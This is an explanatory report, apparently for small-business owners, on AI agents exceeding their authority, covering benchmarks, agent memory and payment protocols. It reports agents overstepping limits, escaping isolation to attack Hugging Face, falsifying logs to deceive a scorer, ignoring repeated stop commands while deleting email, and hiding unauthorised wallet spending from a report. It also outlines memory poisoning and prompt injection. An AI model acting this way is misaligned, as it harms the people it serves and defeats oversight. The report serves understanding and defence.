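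All four models overstepped more under benign pressure than under malicious pressure. This may be partly because developers train models to resist planted commands, and an ordinary shortcut doesn't look like an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches agents to avoid harm more than to respect authority, but their data support this only weakly. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the unauthorised action did direct harm and 20.8 percent when it didn't, a difference that could be chance.

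### Does asking first help?

The overstepping rate was 14.0 percent in runs where the agent consulted the principal before finishing and 21.6 percent in the other runs. The rate was lower with consultation for every model and harness, and the difference remained after statistical adjustment for model, harness, effort and field.

The link between asking and staying within limits is still only an association, because the agents chose when to ask. The adjustment does not account for differences between individual tasks, and an obvious ambiguity in a task may both prompt a question and make the limits easier to keep. In 313 runs the agent both overstepped and contacted the principal, but in 214 of these it made contact only after the first unauthorised action, too late for a refusal to prevent it. Asking beforehand might therefore help more than the 14.0 percent suggests. But counting those 214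 runs as runs without contact would exaggerate the benefit, since an agent that oversteps at its second step has had little time to ask. An experiment to measure the effect would have to randomly assign some agents to ask and others not to.

The simulated principal is also more reliable than most real ones. It always answers and has been told to refuse every unauthorised proposal, while the people in Yan's study who reviewed each action approved 40 percent of those that overreached.

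### One task in five?

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That rate applies to tasks like theirs, not to ordinary use. Every task is derived from a case in which an agent overstepped, and each includes a reason to overstep again. Two-fifths also involve an attacker. Ordinary requests, such as rewording a product description, usually have none of these features.

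Other features of the benchmark could make the figure too low. The judge counts only the unauthorised actions listed in the contract, so any others don't affect an agent's score. Runs also had a limit of five minutes or 35 steps, so the benchmark misses problems that take days to develop. The 19.2 percent figure is useful for comparing agents under pressure, but the tea shop's owner can't use it to estimate how often an agent will exceed its limits.

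In a smaller test, the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 percent of the pairings of agent and task. If each run had carried an independent 19.2 percent chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47 percent. The gap suggests that a given agent tends to overstep on the same tasks each time. An owner with a recurring job can therefore learn a fair amount about how an agent will behave by trying the job a few times on a copy of the data.

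### Spelling out the limit

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines how coding agents' behavior changes when the request states the boundary. An overeager agent carries out a harmless request but also does things the user didn't ask for, such as deleting unrelated files, wiping a backup of old credentials or rewriting configuration the user never mentioned. Each scenario has two versions, identical except that one states what the user consents to. An automatic check admits only scenarios that can distinguish restrained agents from overeager ones, and two separate logs record what the agent does.

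Claude Code never overstepped in the paired scenarios with the statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of them without it. That percentage and the reported significance level imply 13 cases in 76 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 27 percent. It is much more certain that removing the statement increases overstepping, because no pair showed the opposite effect. Removing it raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model the tested products shared.

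The full study by Qu and colleagues covers 500 scenarios, four agent products, six models and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which let the agent continue by default, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands had almost no such advantage in AuthorizationBench, at 18.1 percent against 19.7 and 19.6 percent for the other two harnesses. In that benchmark, agents in all three harnesses could contact the principal when they chose, so the difference in the study by Qu and colleagues may come from OpenHands' compulsory pause.

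A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51 percent of harmless tasks across four products and five models. When asked to move an old database to a new format, all four of the agents shown exposed the credentials of a live system. The overall rate is close to AuthorizationBench's 19.2 percent, but this is probably a coincidence, because both tests were designed to provoke oversteps and each rate depends on how strongly the test does so.

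Qu and colleagues treat the effect of the consent statement as a warning to benchmark writers. They argue that once the prompt spells out the scope, an agent follows the declaration and no longer has to work out the task's limits. The same result is encouraging for people who run agents, because the agent kept to the limits when it had them in writing. Yang and colleagues similarly found that automated reviewers made far fewer mistakes once the request included the missing rules. But people can write down only the limits they think of, and someone who asks an agent to move a database is unlikely to mention the credentials.

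### Agents that knew the rule

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke an explicit written rule. The company was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target program using one specified weakness. The instructions stated that no other method was allowed and that using one would mean failing, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

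OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service for downloading software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some gained access to its production systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that agents also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

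Most of the attackers wanted information about how OpenAI scored the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce flags without solving anything, but they believed a scorer would read their logs and disqualify them, so many looked for ways to deceive it. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contain falsified records of commands, all of which appear to be small trials. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

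Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was off limits. One wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found between three and six transcripts, out of roughly 1,300, in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

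The great majority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part in the attack. But over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Many of the others may have stayed out because they never came across the board, rather than out of restraint.

The enforced limits failed as well. The agents had legitimate access to the download service, and from there they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the service crashed in early July, OpenAI replaced it, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on July 7. It detected the new activity only on July 19, six days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. A software limit doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but an agent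 that searches for holes tests it far more than one that follows its instructions.

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lowest overall rate in AuthorizationBench. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking for the July tests, and many agents ran for days. Good conduct on five-minute tasks is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave when it has days to work on an impossible one.

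METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company remove confidential details. A bigger weakness is that the investigators could not read all the material themselves in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The main events are well documented, but METR's counts of motives are rough.

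### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes much milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

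On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks for randomly selected web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a form there, saying it might have information about one of the killings. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

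The Philadelphia case looks more like an oversight in the assignment's design than an agent straining against a rule. The assignment sent the model to live pages chosen at random, and filling in a form is a fairly obvious example task for a page that has one. The designers seem not to have considered that a made-up entry would matter on some pages. The police, who had to deal with the result, had delegated nothing to Claude and had no chance to set it any limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Software now enforces what the designers had left to the model's judgement.

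### Why agents overstep

Of the usual explanations, vague instructions have the best experimental support, because Qu and colleagues changed only the statement of consent between their paired scenarios. Vagueness also seems to explain the Philadelphia tip reasonably well. It can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions ruled out the shortcut and agents acknowledged this.

Eagerness to finish is a better explanation there. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board, but the two effects are hard to separate because an agent with an impossible task has more reason to keep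 going. Anthropic's September assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents similarly found that the models never departed from trying to solve their exercises, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but continued the attack.

The AuthorizationBench results fit this explanation less well. Agents always had an authorised way to complete the task, and they overstepped about as often in failed runs as in completed ones. In one run, the user wanted a sales target from a file in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing. This could be misdirected eagerness or just poor judgement about where to look, and the scores don't show which.

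One explanation for the eagerness is that training rewards results. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including behaviour the developer didn't want. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. This would be expected if the rewards were responsible, but OpenAI found the increase by looking back at its records and had no model trained without such rewards for comparison.

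The pursuit of a high score also doesn't fully explain the agents' conduct. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, so that others could learn how to cheat. OpenAI thinks that agents first improvised channels for working together because its training rewards them for doing so through an official tool, and that the habit carried over.

These causes call for different remedies from the principal. Rewriting a vague instruction takes a few minutes, but a habit reinforced by training may survive a clear instruction, as it did in July. OpenAI later measured a far lower rate of break-ins under its production set-up, which suggests that a model's surroundings can still restrain it. The tea shop's owner could list exactly which suppliers the agent may use, and would still want the card limit in case all of them are out of stock when the agent has orders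 to fill.

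## What changes when an agent remembers?

A written limit can work only while it is in the text the model receives. On a long job, that text can't include everything that has happened, so the rules the agent follows depend partly on what the harness leaves out and what it brings back from earlier sessions.

### How agents remember

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Several 2026 models accept about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions, conversation and tool results must all fit in this window.

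When the context window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95 percent, the harness starts compaction. It usually asks the model to summarise the work so far, clears the window, and continues from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026), unless the agent can find it again elsewhere, such as in a file.

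Information that must outlast the session goes into persistent memory. The simplest kind is a file of notes that the harness loads at the start of each session, like the tea shop's list of late suppliers. Larger systems use a searchable store. A model extracts short statements from each conversation and merges them with older ones, and the harness later retrieves the few that seem relevant to the task. Some agents also save procedures, such as the steps for handling a return. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) considers procedures the most consequential kind of memory because they directly govern what the agent does. An agent that writes procedures is already, to some extent, changing its own instructions.

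An agent's memory can weaken human control if it loses an instruction from the principal, or if the agent starts treating an entry that nobody approved as an instruction.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. She asked what it was doing and, over the next three minutes, told it three times to stop, but it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced her posts and described her screenshots.

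Yue says her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. Fortune (2026) reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. So a trial on a copy of the data can mislead an owner if the copy is too small to trigger compaction.

Accounts differ on the damage. Fortune reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, and it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. That answer doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just put the rule back into the context window.

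*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether compaction could cause this behaviour. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, was given an inbox and nearly the same instruction. The harness compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, then sent a scripted message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

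The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent then deleted emails in two of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 percent). When the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, possibly because a summary can also misdescribe the job. In one session, "suggest deletions" had become "delete promotional and spam emails". The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of "continue", so the percentages are less precise than they would be from 100 separate trials.

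### How often rules disappear

Both groups of researchers also measured how many of a user's rules remained after compaction.

| Test | Rules still in the summary |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: rules inserted into long transcripts | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues: rules from real software requests | 28.6% at most |
| Salle and colleagues: three rules against cheating, first summary | About 69% |
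| The same, tenth summary | About 36% |
| Salle and colleagues: real Claude Code sessions | 81% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the models. Wang and colleagues mostly used small, openly available ones to write the summaries, and many of their transcripts were separate conversations stitched together. Salle and colleagues ran stronger models on jobs lasting hours, such as rebuilding a program without its source code, and separately examined 44 real sessions. Even among the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Both had explicit instructions from the harness to keep constraints.

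Summaries are most likely to lose the rules that matter most for control. In the real sessions, they lost 6 percent of instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from its half-finished files, but a rule like "don't touch the live database" may exist only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest windows, more frequent compaction barely changed scores on the hours-long jobs, so a good score doesn't show that the rules survived. But losing the rules didn't explain the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed, because it began before the first compaction.

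*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) links lost rules to agents' behavior more directly. In each run, an agent received a rule such as "never email anyone outside the company", did some unrelated work, and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. With the whole conversation in the context window, seven models broke no rules in 189 runs. After compaction, they broke them in 30 percent of runs. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but only 6 for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing personal data.

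Chen also had some models work from summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke the company-specific rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and 53 percent with DeepSeek's, so the agent's willingness to obey was not the main problem. Chen's summaries were unusually short, which inflates the violation rates. In a separate test, lengthening them from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28 percent to 7 percent.

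### When a note becomes an instruction

Suppose a customer tells the tea shop's agent that the shop always refunds postage, and the agent saves "shop refunds postage". A month later, nothing in the note distinguishes it from the owner's policy. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse, in which the memory keeps a claim but loses the record of who made it, which determines what the agent may use it for.

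The study used 350 pairs of conversation histories that differed only in whether a claim came from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise the later action. It tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems stored 26 percent of those claims, and about two-thirds of the stored ones had lost the necessary information about their source. When models received such a memory without its source, they took the forbidden action 50.3 percent of the time. They took the same action 49.4 percent of the time when the user had authorised it, so they effectively couldn't tell the two cases apart.

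In the same way, agents can record their own suggestions as confirmed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined proposals that an agent had made and saved but the user had never acknowledged. The memories presented 86 to 100 percent of them as confirmed.

A saved lesson can also be wrong. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that fetched long lists one page at a time and had learned to stop when a page held fewer items than the page limit. It assumed the limit was 20, but the default was five, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. Many separate episodes had produced this lesson, and the system counted the repetition as support. The developers had to correct it by hand.

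*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how such errors can spread when an agent follows a faulty record and saves the result as a new example. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) shows an extreme case in an artificial set-up with no attacker. After the first step, the agent itself wrote every false record, in good faith, and 99 percent of its stored records became false.

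Outsiders can plant memories too, by putting misleading text in a document or web page that the agent reads. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got GPT-5.5 to save false memories about its user in up to 99.8 percent of attempts. Once an assistant retrieved a planted memory in a later conversation, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found all five memory systems they tested susceptible, though the effects varied widely. The harm may come weeks after the agent read the text, when the owner has little reason to connect the two.

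### Which controls work

The best way to protect a rule is to keep it out of the text the harness summarises. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness preserved whole. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens.

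Wang and colleagues had a small model list the rules in the user's messages and attach that list to each summary. The list retained 90 to 95 percent of the rules. Compliance on two-choice questions rose from about 54 percent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 percent.

Even a rule that survives is only text, though, and software enforces few written rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files for Claude Code in which 84 to 96 percent of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

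Source labels address the opposite problem, where memory entries have too much authority. Zhan and colleagues had a model identify who had made each stored claim and attached a label specifying what the claim could authorise. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while success on authorised tasks stayed at about 40 percent. Only mentioning the source in the memory's text was much less effective, as models in the controlled test still took the forbidden action 40.5 percent of the time. Shah and Kathrotia add that the harness should attach the label when the information arrives, because an attacker can write a false source into a web page.

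Entries also go out of date. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a memory that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy. Expiry dates are a cruder remedy. They suit entries such as a supplier's price better than standing rules, which should last until the owner withdraws them.

Keeping old versions of an agent's notes lets its owner restore them, but traces of removed text can survive elsewhere. In 25 of 63 audited cases, data left on the model's server after an abandoned step changed a later decision, even though the harness had removed the step's text.

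Correcting an agent's notes reduces later failures more than correcting the agent in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied false claims that agents had accepted from users and saved. Retracting a claim in conversation lowered one agent's later failure rate from 36.3 to 33.6 percent, while telling the agent to edit its notes lowered it to 30.3 percent. In a related test, about three-quarters of the claims were still in the notes after two rounds of editing.

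Successfully deleting a memory entry may still leave other entries that the agent derived from it, a problem that *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must still work after the agent has turned the content into a saved procedure. A repair can also fail in the opposite way, by removing good entries along with the bad, and *MemSecBench* (2026) includes this failure in its classification.

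### Twenty minutes of reading

All these corrections depend on somebody noticing the bad entry. In the full test by Zhan and colleagues, the memory system wrote 4,453 entries from what appear to be 700 conversations, or about six per conversation. If the tea shop's agent has 40 conversations a day with customers and suppliers and saves entries at the same rate, it adds about 250 entries a day. The table assumes that the owner spends all 20 minutes reading them.

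| Time per entry | Read each day | Unread each day | Unread after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds: a quick read | 80 | 170 | 5,100 |
| 30 seconds: some thought | 40 | 210 | 6,300 |
| 60 seconds: a look at the original conversation | 20 | 230 | 6,900 |

At 15 seconds per entry, the owner could keep up with only about 12 conversations a day. Reading that quickly, they wouldn't catch "shop refunds postage" unless they remembered never having said it. The rate of six entries is approximate, because memory systems differ in how much they save and merge.

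Sorting the entries would help the owner more than reading them faster. If one entry in ten is a saved procedure or could authorise a payment, refund or price change, the owner could spend half a minute on each of those 25 entries and finish in under 13 minutes. This relies on accurate labels, and the labelling model in the same test gave an entry too much authority 0.6 percent of the time, which would mean one or two a day at the shop. The agent might mistake those for the owner's own instructions, so the owner should still sample some of the entries labelled as approved.

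### Fewer corrections

Memory can also save the owner work, since an agent that forgets corrections needs them repeated. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSessionCollab*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences about how an agent should help them, each working through 20 sessions on every type of problem. With memory, an agent running on Llama 3.3 needed 1.96 corrections per session instead of 2.98. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. In a study with 19 real people, the median coding conversation in the third session took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants said preferences the agent had learned worked less well than ones they restated.

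*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents act on corrections they have stored, using 29 checks drawn from one programmer's real complaints about coding agents. Agents met 31.6 percent of the preferences with no memory, 42.5 percent with a common searchable store, and 55.0 percent with all the rules written out for them. Turning the corrections into rules with a defined scope, and checking the agent's work against them, raised this to 70.1 percent. Storage alone added relatively little, and most of the improvement came from stating the rules clearly and checking that agents followed them.

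An agent that needs fewer corrections may still need as much supervision. The simulated users still responded to every reply, and most of the preferences in both studies concerned matters such as style, explanations and tidying up, where a lapse does little harm. In the main tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used simulated users, agents with the checking system still broke a learned preference in 13 to 15 percent of travel-planning questions and 35 to 69 percent of rounds on a harder benchmark. The tea shop's owner could reasonably stop checking the tone of customer emails after a few good weeks, but these results don't justify leaving refunds unchecked.

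## Who controls the money an agent can spend?

The tea shop's card limits apply even if the agent forgets or ignores its instructions. An owner's protection depends on how the agent holds the money, because each method lets different people cap, freeze or reverse a payment.

### Five ways to hold spending power

The simplest way to let an agent spend money is to give it the owner's card number, but this mixes the agent's purchases with the owner's. A virtual card has its own number and limits. Mastercard began offering one for agents in September 2026, as Sataua reported in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Cardholders can limit how much the agent spends, restrict it to certain retailers, or require approval before checkout.

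A mandate is a signed, checkable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms. A prepaid balance contains only what the owner has loaded. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money in it.

| Method | Who can cap it | Who can freeze it | Who can reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared card | The card issuer, with one limit for owner and agent together | The owner or issuer, which also stops the owner's own purchases | The seller by refund, or the issuer after a dispute |
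| Restricted virtual card | The owner, through the issuer | The owner or issuer, without affecting other cards | The same |
| Signed mandate | The owner, by signing conditions that sellers and payment companies check | The issuer, by blocking the card behind it; otherwise it expires | Depends on the payment method behind it |
| Prepaid balance | The owner, by loading less | The company that holds the balance | The seller, or the company if its terms allow |
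| Wallet whose key the agent holds | The owner, by putting less in, or the wallet's software | For many stablecoins, the issuer; for a currency such as ether, nobody | Only the recipient, by sending the money back |

An owner who keeps a copy of the wallet's key can move the remaining money out, but only if they do so before the agent spends it.

### A purchase under AP2

Card payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let sellers and payment companies check what a user has authorised when an agent buys something. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases with no human present, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

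Suppose the shop's agent is ordering 40 dollars' worth of tins while the owner is available. AP2's *Flow Examples* breaks such a purchase into these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart at the supplier's site. The supplier signs the checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent chooses a card from the owner's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate tells the supplier what the owner is buying. The payment mandate tells the payment companies how much to pay, to whom and from which card.
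3. A "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs ordinary code and no language model, displays both mandates. The owner confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the screen signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The supplier compares the checkout mandate with the cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
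6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates include a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart. So the agent can't get approval for tins and then use that approval to pay for something else.

These mandates are closed, meaning each applies to one finished cart. An owner who will be away instead signs open mandates, which list the conditions a purchase must meet and identify the agent's signing key. The agent later finds a suitable cart and signs the closed mandates itself. The supplier and the credential provider receive both versions and check the purchase against the conditions. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, for example, the user allows the purchase of one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to 200 dollars within the next hour. The agent finds them for 199 dollars and the purchase goes through. A seller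 that can't tell whether a condition is met can bring the user back to approve the purchase.

Conditions can cover products, quantities, sellers, prices, dates, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, and a total budget. Ordinary code has to check them. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text takes over a model's behaviour, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The conditions limit the loss from a bad choice but don't help the agent choose better.

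The protocol still relies on the agent's maker in several places. The agent drafts the mandates from its own interpretation of the request, so the user has to catch any misunderstanding on the approval screen. In one version of the protocol, the signature is made with the maker's key instead of the user's, so it proves only that the maker vouches for the user's approval.

An agent might also use a one-time mandate twice. AP2 forbids this but lets payment companies choose whether to reject the second purchase. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests putting the signing key behind ordinary code that checks each purchase first. It also recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates. The specification doesn't cover managing them through a separate wallet, so an owner who distrusts the agent's app may have to block the card.

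The documentation defines the price condition in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A programmer who confused cents with dollars would set the limit 100 times too high or too low.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google as a format for proving later what a user authorised. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure sign-in, says AP2 coordinates permission while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of it. A bank can check that evidence without relying on the agent company's logs, and each party sees only the details it needs.

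The record has up to three signed layers, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol. The first ties a person to a card and lasts about a year. The second contains limits the user has signed, such as amounts and types of seller. The third, which only unattended purchases need, records what the agent did. A user's permission lasts about 15 minutes for an immediate purchase and between 24 hours and 30 days for an unattended one. An agent spending $200 a day could therefore spend $6,000 under a 30-day permission.

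Such a record can show that an agent exceeded its instructions and still leave open who pays. Mastercard told Fortune that today's card protections would also apply to purchases by agents. Sataua reports that when Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard referred to Verifiable Intent and did not name anyone.

### Payments too small to approve

x402 is a protocol for payments between programs, many of them only a few cents. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved in 1997 and hardly anyone used. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, revived it in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains how it works. An agent requests some data, and the server replies with code 402, a price, an address and the currencies it accepts. The agent's wallet signs the payment automatically,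 and the server provides the data. The agent needs no account and no human approval.

Many of these payments use the stablecoin USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar. x402 can also carry card payments. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard tool built on x402. The owner of a small snack business uses it to give an agent 400 dollars to buy images, music and advertising space for a campaign.

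Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, counted more than 138 million agent payments on Coinbase's Base network by September 2026, as Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). FintecDaily reports that 87 percent of them were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. A separate study, covered in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), counted 136.7 million payments on Base worth 44.1 million dollars, an average of 32 cents, so the larger payments must account for most of the money. The study also found that payment totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service.

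Payments this small make individual approval impractical. At ten cents each, the tea shop's daily 200 dollars would cover 2,000 purchases, and the owner would have 0.6 seconds for each in the 20 minutes available. The basic x402 exchange doesn't check how much the agent has already spent, so the wallet or the harness must enforce a cap. Amazon Web Services now offers budget and time limits for agents' payments.

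### Where the standards and products stand

Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. Two FIDO working groups are still developing AP2, which remains at version 0.2. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments. The framework would give sellers, banks and card networks a way to find out what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together, according to McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026).

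Companies have released products before the standards are finished. Mastercard launched its virtual card on September 17, 2026, while Visa was still deploying a rival service, Intelligent Commerce. In November, Visa released a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The tea shop's owner can therefore get a capped card now, but probably can't count on every supplier to check a mandate.

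A seller can stop a purchase by refusing to deal with an agent, even when the agent has money and permission to spend it. Amazon and JPMorgan are blocking agents that can pay in cryptocurrency, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026).

### Under the cap but not authorised

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, while authorisation may also cover what it buys, from whom and why. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, describes a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent 31 dollars on a dozen eggs, including a three-dollar priority fee and a three-dollar tip, without asking for confirmation. The tea shop's 50-dollar limit would have allowed the purchase.

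An agent can also exceed its authority by spending less. If a company approves a renewal with one supplier, accepting a cheaper offer from another falls outside that approval, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. The company may have chosen the first supplier for its reliability, which the agent can't judge from the price.

An AP2 mandate could prevent the switch by naming the supplier. It could also specify the tins by product number, but AP2 has no standard condition for "only if we're running low". AP2 allows new conditions, so someone could write one, but the software checking it would need access to the shop's stock records. A mandate can capture less of the owner's intention when a purchase requires more judgement.

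Two experiments from 2025 suggest how an agent can keep to its budget and still shop badly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied products' positions, prices and labels. The agents favoured products in certain positions on the page, which differed between models, and penalised those labelled as sponsored. Updating a model could change which products it bought. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly helped a business far more than making a better offer.

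Those models are now old, and the exact biases have probably changed. But if similar biases persist, a model update could move the tea shop's orders from one supplier to another without any change in the owner's instructions. The card statement would show the new supplier's name but not why the agent had switched.

A spending cap also covers only the money the owner gave the agent. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model updating a cryptocurrency trading app failed to get free tokens for testing it. The model then used a funded wallet without permission to pay the fees, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The tokens were for a test network and had little real value. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the model left the spending out of its report. Owners should therefore check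 spending against the bank's or wallet's own records and keep the keys to other accounts out of the agent's reach.

### Fifty sub-agents and one allowance

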